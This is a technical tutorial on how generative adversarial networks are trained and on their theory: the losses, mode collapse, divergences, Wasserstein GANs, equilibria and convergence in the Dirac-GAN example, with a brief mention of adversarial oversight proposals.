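# How generative adversarial networks gain capability from opposed objectives, and what that implies for AI oversight

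## How the two networks are trained

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other until one can produce convincing artificial data, most often images. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given sample came from a collection of real data. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real data from generated samples, and adjusts the generator to make the discriminator err. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, when deep learning was far better at classifying data than at producing it. They attributed the gap to probability calculations that earlier generative models needed and that nobody could carry out exactly. Some of those models also relied on Markov chains, long sequences of small random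 changes, to draw a sample, whereas a GAN's generator produces one in a single pass.

Researchers have since applied opposed objectives beyond images. In some proposals for supervising advanced AI, one system argues against another, or checks its work, in front of a weaker judge. Whether the record of GANs supports these proposals depends on what makes GAN training work.

### The networks and their shared objective

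The generator is a function G with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input z is a list of random numbers drawn from a simple fixed distribution, such as a uniform or Gaussian, and its output G(z) has the same format as the data. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits and one of the datasets in the 2014 experiments, the output is 784 brightness values, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. Because z is random, G(z) is a random image, so the generator defines a probability distribution over images. Training aims to bring that distribution as close as possible to the distribution of the real data. The discriminator is a second function, D, which takes an image x and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that x is real.

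Goodfellow and colleagues scored both networks with a single value function:

V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E_x means the average over real data and E_z the average over the random input. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low one. Logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1 are never positive, so V cannot exceed zero, the value for perfect classification. A discriminator that returns 0.9 on every real image and 0.2 on every generated one scores log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. One that returns 0.5 on everything scores about −1.39. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it, so training is a minimax game.

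### One round of training

Nobody can compute the best discriminator for each generator outright, so the 2014 algorithm plays the game in small alternating steps. Each step follows a gradient, the list of slopes that gives how a quantity would change if each parameter moved slightly. A round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of m random inputs and run them through the generator to get m generated samples. Draw m real examples from the dataset.
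2. Run the discriminator on both batches, compute the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))), and move the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises it. The generator's parameters stay fixed.
3. Do steps 1 and 2 k times in all, with fresh batches each time.
4. Draw m new random inputs, generate samples, run the discriminator on them, and move the generator's parameters one small step in the direction that lowers the average of log(1 − D(G(z))). Now the discriminator's parameters stay fixed.

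The engineer chooses k, the number of discriminator steps before each generator update. Training the discriminator to perfection before every update would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would also lead to overfitting, where the discriminator learns quirks of the particular training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a few steps keep the discriminator near its best as long as the generator changes slowly. They used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Two years later, in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) still preferred one step for each network, now taken simultaneously. He presented this as an opinion from practice and reported that extra discriminator steps do not usually bring a clear improvement.

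Step 2 is ordinary supervised learning. The discriminator is a two-class classifier, and every training example needs a label, 1 for real or 0 for generated. Labels are often the expensive part of supervised learning because people have to supply them. Here the training program can assign them automatically because it drew each sample itself and knows the source. The labels are always correct, however well or badly either network performs, because they record only the sample's origin. A generated digit that no person could distinguish from a real one is still labeled 0.

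Step 4 uses no real data. The generator's loss depends only on D(G(z)), and as Goodfellow points out, the generator learns about the data only through what the discriminator has learned. The chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to one generator parameter by combining how the loss changes with the discriminator's output, how that output changes with each pixel of the generated image, and how each pixel changes with the parameter. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing such slopes, works backwards through the discriminator without changing it and continues into the generator.

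The generator learns mainly from the pixel slopes. An MNIST image has 784 of them, each showing whether making that pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the discriminator's estimate that the image is real. A verdict of "fake" alone would give the generator one number per image and no indication of how to change the pixels. Goodfellow compares this training to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, except that the generator's updates use the slope of the reward as well as its size, and the reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns. The slopes exist only if the generator's output can vary smoothly, so the method cannot be applied directly to text, where one word cannot be changed gradually into another.

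Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that keeping the data away from the generator may also bring a statistical advantage, since training never copies pieces of the examples directly into the generator's parameters. Goodfellow later went further and called GANs resistant to overfitting. The argument is plausible but not a guarantee, because the discriminator does train on the examples, can overfit to them, and can pass what it has memorised to the generator through the slopes. The evidence in 2014 was a figure that set generated samples beside their nearest training examples, to show that the generator had not memorised them.

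### Two losses for the generator

Step 4 uses the minimax loss, log(1 − D(G(z))), which gives the generator tiny gradients early in training, when it has most to learn. At that stage the generator's images look nothing like the data, so the discriminator rejects them with high confidence, and the loss is nearly flat in that region. In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the generator should instead minimise the non-saturating loss, −log D(G(z)), which is equivalent to maximising log D(G(z)).

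A short calculation shows the difference. The discriminator's last layer produces a raw score a, called the logit, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability by D = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The derivative of the minimax loss with respect to a is −D. The derivative of the non-saturating loss is −(1 − D). Both are negative, so under either loss the generator's update pushes the logit up, but the sizes differ:

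| D(G(z)) | Size of gradient, minimax loss | Size of gradient, non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

At D(G(z)) = 0.01, where the discriminator assigns a 99 per cent probability that the image is generated, the non-saturating loss gives a signal 99 times as strong as the minimax loss does. (Goodfellow puts a factor of one half in front of both losses, which halves every entry but leaves the ratios unchanged.) The choice of loss also changes which samples in a batch count most. Suppose one sample scores 0.01 and another 0.5. The minimax loss gives the higher-scoring sample fifty times the weight of the other, while the non-saturating loss gives the lower-scoring sample about twice the weight of the other. Both losses only rescale the slopes that come back from the discriminator, so if the logit is flat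 around a generated image, the generator gets no direction from either.

The substitution also means the game is no longer zero-sum. In the minimax version, one network's gain is exactly the other's loss. With the non-saturating loss, a generated sample gives the discriminator a loss of −log(1 − D) and the generator a loss of −log D. These add up to about 1.39 when D is 0.5 and about 4.62 when D is 0.01, so they no longer cancel. Goodfellow makes the same point and adds that no single value function describes the game used in practice. He regards the minimax version as mostly of theoretical interest and gives one reason for using the non-saturating version, which is that each network should have a strong gradient when it is losing.

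The networks still push D(G(z)) in opposite directions, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the change does not move the game's fixed point, where neither update has any effect. But a theorem about the minimax game does not automatically hold for the game practitioners play. Goodfellow also says the game can be seen as cooperative, with the discriminator acting as a teacher for the generator, though he adds that this view had not yet led to any change in the mathematics.

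### Equilibrium, mode collapse and FID

Training an ordinary network means reducing one loss until it stops falling. A GAN has two losses, and each depends partly on the other network's parameters, so a step that lowers one may raise the other, and training can circle without settling. Training would naturally stop at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. At the equilibrium of the ideal game, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator returns 1/2 for every image. Neither can gain by changing, because no classifier can beat a guess when the two sources have identical distributions, and the generator's loss is the same whatever it produces when the discriminator always returns 1/2. *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, an interview by Bauman (2025), compares the discriminator at this point to an art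 critic who can do no better than toss a coin over every picture. For real networks, Goodfellow uses a weaker, local definition of equilibrium, under which neither player gains by making a small change to its own parameters.

Training often ends in mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the variety in the data. A mode is a region where the data cluster, such as the sevens in MNIST. A collapsed generator maps many different z to the same output, or to outputs that barely differ. Goodfellow reports that total collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, a generator may produce images that all share a colour or texture, or several views of the same dog. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues called the problem "the Helvetica scenario" and warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

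Step 4 shows why. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator minimizes its loss by mapping every z to the single image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The loss scores each image separately, so it doesn't reward variety. Only the next discriminator updates can correct this, because the discriminator can then learn that an image the generator produces far too often is probably fake.

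The training losses are little help in judging the finished generator, since each measures one network against the current state of the other. The usual test for a generative model measures the probability it assigns to unseen real data, but a GAN's generator only produces samples and assigns no probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues instead placed a small Gaussian bump on each generated sample and measured the resulting density at test images. Their GAN scored 225 on MNIST, against 214 for the best other model they listed. On a database of faces it scored 2057, against 2110 for another model, a gap about the size of the error margins. They warned that the method has high variance and does poorly in high dimensions, and claimed only that their samples were "at least competitive" with those of the better existing models.

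Later work on images mostly reports the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, researchers pass a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, an existing network for classifying photographs, and keep the network's internal features for each image instead of its classification. They summarise each set by the average of those features and how they vary together, then compute a distance between the two summaries. A lower FID is better. Garbled images and missing variety both raise the FID, so researchers cannot tell from the FID alone which fault a generator has. It also does not measure differences that Inception's features don't capture.

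### Origins and the priority dispute

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with competition driving both to improve until nobody can tell counterfeit money from real. Noise-contrastive estimation, a similar earlier technique, fits a model by using it to separate data from random noise. The noise source never changes, so learning slows dramatically once the model is even roughly right about a small part of the data. A GAN replaces the fixed noise with a generator that improves during training.

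Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on competing neural networks in the early 1990s, disputes that the central idea of GANs was new. Schmidhuber (2019) presents them as an application of his 1990 "artificial curiosity", in which one network generates outputs, a second predicts their effects, and each minimises what the other maximises. On this account, a GAN is the case where the effect is 1 if the output belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. An earlier exchange concerned another of his methods, predictability minimization (PM), in which one network predicts each unit of a code from the other units while the encoder learns to defeat the prediction. In the peer reviews that the NIPS conference posted for *Generative Adversarial Nets*, an anonymous reviewer asked whether GANs should be called "inverse PM". Goodfellow and colleagues replied that each network in PM has its own objective, whereas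 GANs play a minimax game on a single value function. In the conference version, they added that competition is the sole training criterion in a GAN but only a supplementary one in PM. Schmidhuber rejects the first distinction and maintains that PM is also a minimax game. That distinction also doesn't hold for the non-saturating version of GANs, which gives each network its own objective. Neither the 2014 reply nor the paper's discussion of related work addresses artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber has a good claim to the general scheme of two networks with opposite objectives. The 2014 paper's narrower contribution was to train a generator entirely through that opposition, with real data and free labels on one side.

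## What the theory of the ideal game proves

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best in the minimax game only when it copies the data distribution exactly. The proof assumes an idealised game in which each player may choose any function. Later theorists worked out how much of the result holds when the networks and the data are finite.

### The best discriminator and the generator's cost

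Hold the generator fixed. Write p_data(x) for the probability of image x under the real data and p_g(x) for its probability under the generator. The value function V is then a sum over images, to which each image contributes

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

An unrestricted discriminator can choose D(x) separately for every image, so it can maximise each contribution on its own. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p_data(x)/D(x) − p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), and setting it to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

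D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

In an equal mix of real and generated images, the best discriminator's output, D*(x), is the fraction of copies of image x that are real. D*(x) therefore encodes the ratio of x's probability among real images to its probability among generated ones, and the discriminator can be trained without knowing either probability.

Putting D* back into V leaves a cost that depends only on the generator. Let m be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Then

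C(G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m)

Here KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD, is half the sum of the two KL terms, so

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g)

The generator's lowest possible loss is −log 4, or about −1.386, and it reaches this only when p_g = p_data. At that point, the optimal discriminator D* outputs 1/2 for every image.

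A case with only two possible images, A and B, shows the arithmetic:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability under the generator | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Optimal discriminator D* | 0.357 | 0.833 |

The value is 0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 = −1.183, which is 0.203 above the minimum. The divergence is half that difference, or 0.102 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It can be at most log 2, about 0.693.

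The generator lowers its loss by moving probability towards B, which the discriminator rates more highly. A modest move to (0.8, 0.2) halves the divergence to 0.051. But the generator's best reply to this discriminator is to put all its probability on B, which raises the divergence to 0.216, more than double its starting value. This is the mechanism behind mode collapse, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) proves that collapsing onto a single point is the best reply to any fixed continuous discriminator. The ideal game leads to the data distribution only if the discriminator responds before the generator has moved far.

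### What the convergence proof assumes

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that alternating updates reach the minimum. For a fixed discriminator, V changes linearly with p_g, because the generator's probabilities enter only as weights in an average. The cost C(G) is the maximum of these linear functions at each p_g, so it is convex (bowl-shaped). It therefore has no false minima, and small steps downhill end at p_g = p_data.

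This proof assumes that both players have unlimited capacity, that the discriminator reaches its exact optimum before every generator update, and that the generator's updates adjust the probabilities of images directly. In the 2014 experiments, the discriminator took only one gradient step before each generator update. Real updates also adjust weights, and one weight affects the probabilities of many images, so a loss that is bowl-shaped in the probabilities need not be bowl-shaped in the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this and appealed to the excellent performance of such networks in practice, which is a reason to try the method but does not repair the proof.

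V also averages over the true data distribution, but training has only a finite set of examples. With unlimited capacity, the theorem's perfect generator would then just reproduce the training images.

Finally, the theorem covers the minimax loss, but practitioners mostly use the non-saturating one. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed that, against an optimal discriminator, the gradient of that loss at each update equals the gradient of KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 JSD(p_g, p_data). They called the minus sign an apparent fault because that term pushes the two distributions apart. However, the whole expression simplifies to 2 KL(m ‖ p_data), where m is the equal mixture of the two distributions, and this is never negative and is zero only when they match. The target is therefore the same as before, but the penalties differ.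 The penalty for producing images that almost never occur in the data has no upper limit, while the penalty for leaving out part of the data is limited. A generator that reproduces half of the data perfectly and omits the rest has a penalty of only 0.26, whereas KL(p_data ‖ p_g), which traditional maximum-likelihood training minimises, would be infinite. Arjovsky and Bottou took this imbalance as the explanation for GANs' realistic images and their frequent mode collapse.

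### When the two distributions do not overlap

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can guide the generator only if it falls as the generator improves. Arjovsky and Bottou argued that for images it usually stays flat. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes a typical generator, which turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64 image with 4,096 pixels. Because only those 100 numbers vary, all its possible images lie on thin surfaces of at most 100 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space. Arjovsky and Bottou proved this for networks built from standard layers. They could not prove that real images also lie on a thin surface, but they cited strong evidence for it.

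Two thin surfaces in a large space almost never coincide. Two curves on a sheet of paper may cross at a few points, but if they shared a whole stretch, the slightest random shift of either one would separate them. The crossing points have zero probability. Some discriminator can therefore return 1 on nearly all real images and 0 on nearly all generated ones, and its output will be constant around almost every one of them. The divergence is then log 2, its maximum, and V is zero. This holds however close the surfaces are, so a generator whose images differ imperceptibly from real photographs gets the same divergence as one that produces static.

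A better discriminator therefore gives the generator a weaker training signal. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the discriminator's outputs and slopes come within ε of the perfect discriminator's, the generator's gradient under the minimax loss is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M bounds how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's parameters. The ideal proof requires an optimal discriminator at every step, but here an optimal discriminator leaves no gradient. The non-saturating loss avoids this failure. However, if the discriminator's remaining errors behave like random noise, independent in its outputs and its slopes, the updates have infinite variance and favour no direction. Arjovsky and Bottou conceded that the independence assumption is too strong.

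The argument applies only to a near-perfect discriminator. A discriminator that gets one training step per round may stay imperfect enough to give the generator useful slopes. Later experiments tested whether the lack of overlap prevents learning. Arjovsky and Bottou themselves proposed adding random noise to the real and generated images, which thickens both surfaces until they overlap.

### Changing the quantity the game minimises

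The Jensen-Shannon divergence is only one possible target. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed how to build a similar game for any f-divergence, a family of measures that average f(p_data/p_g) over generated samples, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. In place of a probability, the discriminator returns a number T(x), and training raises

E_data[T(x)] − E_g[f*(T(x))]

where f*(t) is the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. The best choice of T is f′(p_data/p_g), the slope of f at the ratio of the two probabilities, so the discriminator again encodes that ratio. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(u) = u log u − (u + 1) log(u + 1) gives the original GAN.

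A discriminator of limited capacity gives only a lower bound on the divergence. Nowozin and colleagues checked this by fitting one Gaussian to a mixture of several, a case they could compute exactly. For all five divergences they tried, the trained game's value was below the true minimum, for example 0.515 against 0.571 for the Jeffrey divergence. The choice of divergence also changed the fit, with a best-fitting mean of 1.01 for KL(p_data ‖ p_g) and 1.58 for KL(p_g ‖ p_data). On photographs of classrooms, however, three different divergences produced "equally realistic samples". Nowozin and colleagues explained that the choice affects the result only when the generator cannot match the data. They compared the images by eye, but the result gives some reason to doubt that GANs owe their sharp images to the Jensen-Shannon divergence in particular.

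Every f-divergence has the problem of thin surfaces. Each depends only on the ratio p_data/p_g, and when the surfaces don't overlap, that ratio is zero or infinite everywhere on them, no matter how far apart they are.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed the target to the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth-mover distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. In the two-image example, the generator has to move 0.4 of its probability from A to B, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 times the distance between the two images. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, by contrast, is 0.102 however far apart the images are.

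"Wasserstein GAN" illustrates the advantage of the Wasserstein distance with two parallel lines. The real data are spread evenly along a vertical segment, and the generator's samples are spread along an identical segment a distance θ to one side. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it shrinks steadily as the generator's segment moves closer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.693 for every θ above zero and drops to zero only when the segments coincide.

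Nobody can search all the ways of moving probability between two distributions of images, but an equivalent formula turns the Wasserstein distance into a game. The discriminator can now return any real number as its score, and it learns to maximize E_data[D(x)] − E_g[D(x)]. Its scores for any two images may differ by no more than the distance between those images, a restriction that makes the function 1-Lipschitz. For the parallel segments, the best discriminator's score rises at slope 1 from the generated segment to the real one, so every generated sample gets a usable slope. Without the restriction, the score could jump somewhere between the segments and stay flat on either side, leaving the generated samples with no slope to follow.

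*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) notes that the Wasserstein distance is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere under mild assumptions. Wasserstein GANs estimate this distance with a discriminator that must be 1-Lipschitz, a restriction that is difficult to enforce on a neural network. The original Wasserstein GAN clipped every weight to a small range. *Learning GANs and Ensembles Using Discrepancy* (2019) recounts that clipping can waste the network's capacity and make gradients explode or vanish, which led researchers to replace it with a gradient penalty, applied at points on straight lines between real and generated samples. With either method, the trained discriminator is a finite network rather than the best of all 1-Lipschitz functions, so a Wasserstein GAN does not minimise the true Wasserstein distance.

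### What a limited discriminator cannot detect

That gap between the ideal measure and the one a network can compute is partly helpful. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed that no realistic amount of data is enough to estimate either ideal measure. They drew two sets of samples from the same high-dimensional Gaussian, scaled so that a typical point lies about 1 from the centre. Unless the sets are exponentially large in the number of dimensions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is almost certainly log 2 and the Wasserstein distance at least 1.1, although the true difference is zero. By the same reasoning, an unrestricted discriminator could perfectly separate two batches of real photographs.

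A discriminator with p parameters does not have this problem, because it cannot fit itself to arbitrary points. However, it can fail to detect a lack of variety. Suppose a generator only ever outputs m images, drawn at random from the real distribution. Arora and colleagues proved that if m is at least about a constant times p log(p/ε)/ε², then with probability at least 1 − e^(−p) no setting of the discriminator's parameters raises its objective more than ε above the value for guessing. Ignoring the logarithm, this means the discriminator can barely distinguish a list of roughly p/ε² images from the whole distribution. The theorem requires an objective with bounded values and limited slopes. The original logarithmic objective does not meet this requirement, but a slightly altered version does.

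The proof is a counting argument:

1. Fix one discriminator. Its average score over m random images is very likely to be close to its average over the full distribution, and the chance of a gap larger than ε shrinks exponentially as mε² grows.
2. Settings of the parameters that differ only slightly give nearly the same scores, so the number of meaningfully different discriminators is finite. It grows roughly exponentially with p.
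3. Once mε² is well above p, the chance of failure for one discriminator is so small that it remains small when summed over all of them. The same m images then satisfy every discriminator at once.

More training data does not help the discriminator, because the theorem holds even with unlimited real images. Extra images give a more accurate estimate of each discriminator's average score on real data, but for every discriminator available, the true average is already within ε of its average on the generator's m images. A larger network can find a difference because it can perform tests that the smaller one could not, but a generator with a proportionally longer list would pass those tests too.

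The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, far more than the roughly 200,000 faces in CelebA, a standard dataset. A generator with that much variety would satisfy most users. The theorem also proves only that such a generator exists, and training might never find it. But Arora and colleagues were concerned with distributions whose number of distinct modes grows exponentially with dimension, and even 100 million images would cover a negligible part of those.

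The counting argument applies to any kind of data and to any judge, neural network or not, that scores samples one at a time using a test from a limited repertoire. Such a judge can certify only that the samples pass the tests in that repertoire. Arora and colleagues made this point about people, noting that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, a GAN's output could look entirely realistic even though the GAN had not learned the true distribution. But the result concerns missing variety, and a limited judge may still be very good at spotting a single bad sample. The theorem also does not cover tests that examine many samples together, such as looking for repeats, which is the idea behind the birthday-paradox test that researchers later applied to trained GANs.

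### Whether an equilibrium exists

If the generator can reproduce the data exactly, a generator that does so and a constant discriminator form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the game may have no equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single move, but it has one in which both choose at random, and von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to a wide class of zero-sum games. In a GAN, choosing at random means drawing a network from a collection before producing each sample.

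Arora and colleagues proved that a moderate number of generators is enough for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Against discriminators with p parameters, about p/ε² generators are needed, again ignoring logarithms, and the discriminator's strategy is to return 1/2 for everything. They also showed how to combine the generators into a single network, one layer deeper and with roughly p² parameters, that uses part of its random input to select a generator. The result assumes nothing about the data. It assumes only that each small generator can be set to output approximately any one image, and the proof requires nothing more of it. The equilibrium may therefore be little more than a memorised list of images, so its existence is no evidence that the generator has learned the distribution.

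The theorem inspired a practical method that trains up to five generators and five discriminators together. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the method raised the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality where higher is better, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN of about the same total size reached 7.34. Mixing seems to help, but the theorem can't explain why, because it requires far more than five generators.

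Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, studied the opposite case, where the generator is too restricted to match the data. They proved that several kinds of GAN have no equilibrium when the data are Gaussian and the generator can produce only narrower Gaussians. Restricted generators matter because practitioners often restrict the generator on purpose to stabilise training.

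A one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN shows why. Let the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and let the generator choose any mean but no standard deviation above 1. Its best choice is mean 0 and standard deviation 1, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.80 from the data. The optimal discriminator is then D(x) = |x|, because values far from zero are more likely to be real. If that discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower the game's value by moving its mean away from zero. At a mean of 3, the value falls from 0.80 to about −1.40, while the true distance rises to at least 3. The best generator is therefore not stable against its best discriminator, and no other pair is stable either.

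The game can have an equilibrium even when the generator fails to match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that, in the Wasserstein games they studied, the best generator is part of an equilibrium when the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

They also trained three standard kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator updates each, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. In all six runs, the generator's loss fell quickly and the images lost their quality completely. These GANs had therefore produced good images without being at an equilibrium. The experiment does not rule out an equilibrium elsewhere.

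Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a weaker kind of equilibrium, the proximal equilibrium, in which each change to the generator is evaluated after the discriminator has made a limited response. They proved that the best generator satisfies it in Wasserstein GANs under some further conditions. When they repeated the frozen-discriminator test but let the discriminator adjust briefly before each generator update, starting each time from its trained state, the images kept their quality. The discriminator's ability to respond had kept the generator from getting worse, and no fixed set of scores could do the same.

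Even when an exact equilibrium exists, players may not reach it. Arora and colleagues gave an example with three equally likely data points spaced evenly around a circle. The generator has three points to place, so it can match the data exactly. The discriminator has three bumps to place, which give high scores to nearby locations. If the generator's points all start on one data point and each player in turn makes its best reply, the discriminator puts its bumps near the two data points that the generator has missed. One of those must get at least two bumps, so the generator moves all three of its points there. The discriminator again favours the two missed points, and the generator jumps again, covering one data point at a time and never settling.

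## What the theory of gradient training proves

In that example each player jumps straight to its best reply, and the size of those jumps could be why the players don't reach an equilibrium. The networks in a real GAN take small steps along their gradients, but these need not reach an equilibrium either, even when there is only one and the generator can match the data exactly. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) proves this with a GAN that has only two parameters.

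### The Dirac-GAN

Every real data point in this GAN is the number 0. The generator ignores its random input and always outputs the same number, θ, which is its only parameter. (A distribution with all its probability on one point is a Dirac distribution, hence the name.) The discriminator is a straight line through zero, D(x) = ψx, and its only parameter is the slope ψ. D(x) here is a raw score, and Mescheder and colleagues reverse its usual direction, so a high score marks a sample as generated. The discriminator raises, and the generator lowers,

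L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0)

The function f sets the loss. Setting f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) gives the original minimax loss, and f(t) = t gives the Wasserstein loss without the limit on the discriminator's slope. In both cases, the only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every input the same score.

Take f(t) = t, which makes the arithmetic easy. The derivative of L with respect to θ is ψ, and the derivative with respect to ψ is θ. If both networks update at the same moment with step size h, then

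θ ← θ − hψ and ψ ← ψ + hθ

Training starts at (θ, ψ) = (1, 0) with h = 0.1. The discriminator is flat there, so the generator has no slope to follow and the first update changes only ψ, moving the pair to (1, 0.1). The next two updates bring it to (0.99, 0.2) and (0.97, 0.299). θ is now moving toward the data at 0, but the discriminator keeps getting steeper as long as θ is positive. After 16 updates θ is about −0.03, very close to the data, but ψ is 1.08, so the next update pushes the generator another 0.11 past it. ψ then starts to fall, and by the time it reaches zero the generator is slightly farther from the data than it was at the start, on the other side. A full lap takes about 63 updates.

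The pair also drifts outwards. Each simultaneous update multiplies θ² + ψ² by exactly 1.01, because the cross terms cancel, so the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01 per step and about 1.64 over 100 steps. A smaller step size slows the drift without stopping it. Each lap ends 37 per cent further out at h = 0.1 and 3 per cent further out at h = 0.01. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the distance never shrinks under simultaneous updates, whatever the starting point, step size or choice of f, as long as the slope of f is never zero.

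Alternating updates are more stable. The generator updates θ first, and the discriminator then updates ψ using the new θ, so the first three rounds give (θ, ψ) = (1, 0.1), (0.99, 0.199) and (0.970, 0.296). After every round, θ² + ψ² − 0.1θψ equals 1, so the pair circles the equilibrium forever on an ellipse, at a distance between 0.976 and 1.026. Extra discriminator steps per round change the ellipse, and with enough of them, or a large enough step size, the cycle becomes unstable too.

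The continuous system, the idealised case of infinitely small steps, falls between these two. The rate of change of θ² + ψ² is then 2θ(−ψ) + 2ψθ, which is zero, so the pair moves in a circle. The rotation therefore comes from the game, and simultaneous steps add the outward drift.

The non-saturating loss makes little difference. With f(t) = t, it is the same as the minimax loss here. With the logarithmic f, it pulls the continuous system towards the equilibrium, but so weakly that getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as long. Simultaneous updates still fail to converge at any step size. Mescheder and colleagues also tried giving the two networks different learning rates, a popular remedy at the time, and saw no sign of convergence.

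### Growth, decay and rotation

Nobody can trace the path of a GAN with millions of parameters by hand, but the Jacobian provides a general test of its behaviour near an equilibrium. The Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how each parameter's update changes when any parameter moves slightly away from the equilibrium. Its eigenvalues, which may be complex, describe how such a small departure develops. The real part gives the rate at which the departure grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative), and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Gemp and Mahadevan (2018) point out in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* that rotation separates games from ordinary training. When a single network minimises a single loss, the Jacobian is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are real, so the parameters cannot rotate around the equilibrium.

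In the Dirac-GAN with f(t) = t, the update direction is (−ψ, θ), and its Jacobian is

| | Change in θ | Change in ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on θ's update | 0 | −1 |
| Effect on ψ's update | 1 | 0 |

The eigenvalues are i and −i. (For other choices of f, they are i and −i times the slope of f at zero.) Their real parts are zero, so the motion is pure rotation with no decay. A simultaneous step of size h multiplies a departure by 1 + hμ, where μ is the eigenvalue. For h = 0.1 and μ = i, this factor is 1 + 0.1i, and its size is √1.01, the growth factor found above.

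If the eigenvalues are −a ± bi, with a positive, simultaneous updates converge only when the learning rate h is below 2a/(a² + b²). With weak damping and ordinary rotation, say a = 0.01 and b = 1, the limit is about 0.02. A GAN that converges in theory can therefore need a learning rate too small to be practical.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that, under some further conditions, unmodified GANs converge locally when the data and the generated samples spread over the full space. The Dirac-GAN violates that assumption because its data is a single point. Real images probably violate it too, since they appear to lie on thin surfaces, and Mescheder and colleagues argue that the mechanism that keeps the Dirac-GAN from converging then applies to them as well. The discriminator's score may slope in directions that lead off the surface, where there are no images. Once the generator matches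 the data, minimizing the discriminator's loss does not flatten that slope, which keeps pushing the generator off the surface.

The example depends on the form of the discriminator, though. Adding a squared term, so that D(x) = ψ₁x² + ψ₂x, gives the Dirac-GAN stable equilibria without any other change. At these equilibria, the score is lowest at the data and rises on either side, which holds the generator in place. Mescheder and colleagues identify two families of such stable solutions and say it is unclear when they exist for high-dimensional data. They proved that unmodified training does not always converge locally, which is weaker than proving that it never does.

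### Gradient penalties as damping

Since the trouble is a discriminator that stays steep when it should be flat, the obvious fix is to charge it for steepness. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simple gradient penalties:

R1 = (γ/2) E_data[‖∇D(x)‖²]

R2 = (γ/2) E_g[‖∇D(x)‖²]

Here ∇D(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. R1 averages the squared norm of this gradient over real data, and R2 averages it over generated samples. Training subtracts the penalty from the discriminator's objective and leaves the generator's objective unchanged.

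In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal γψ²/2, and the discriminator's update becomes

ψ ← ψ + h(θ − γψ)

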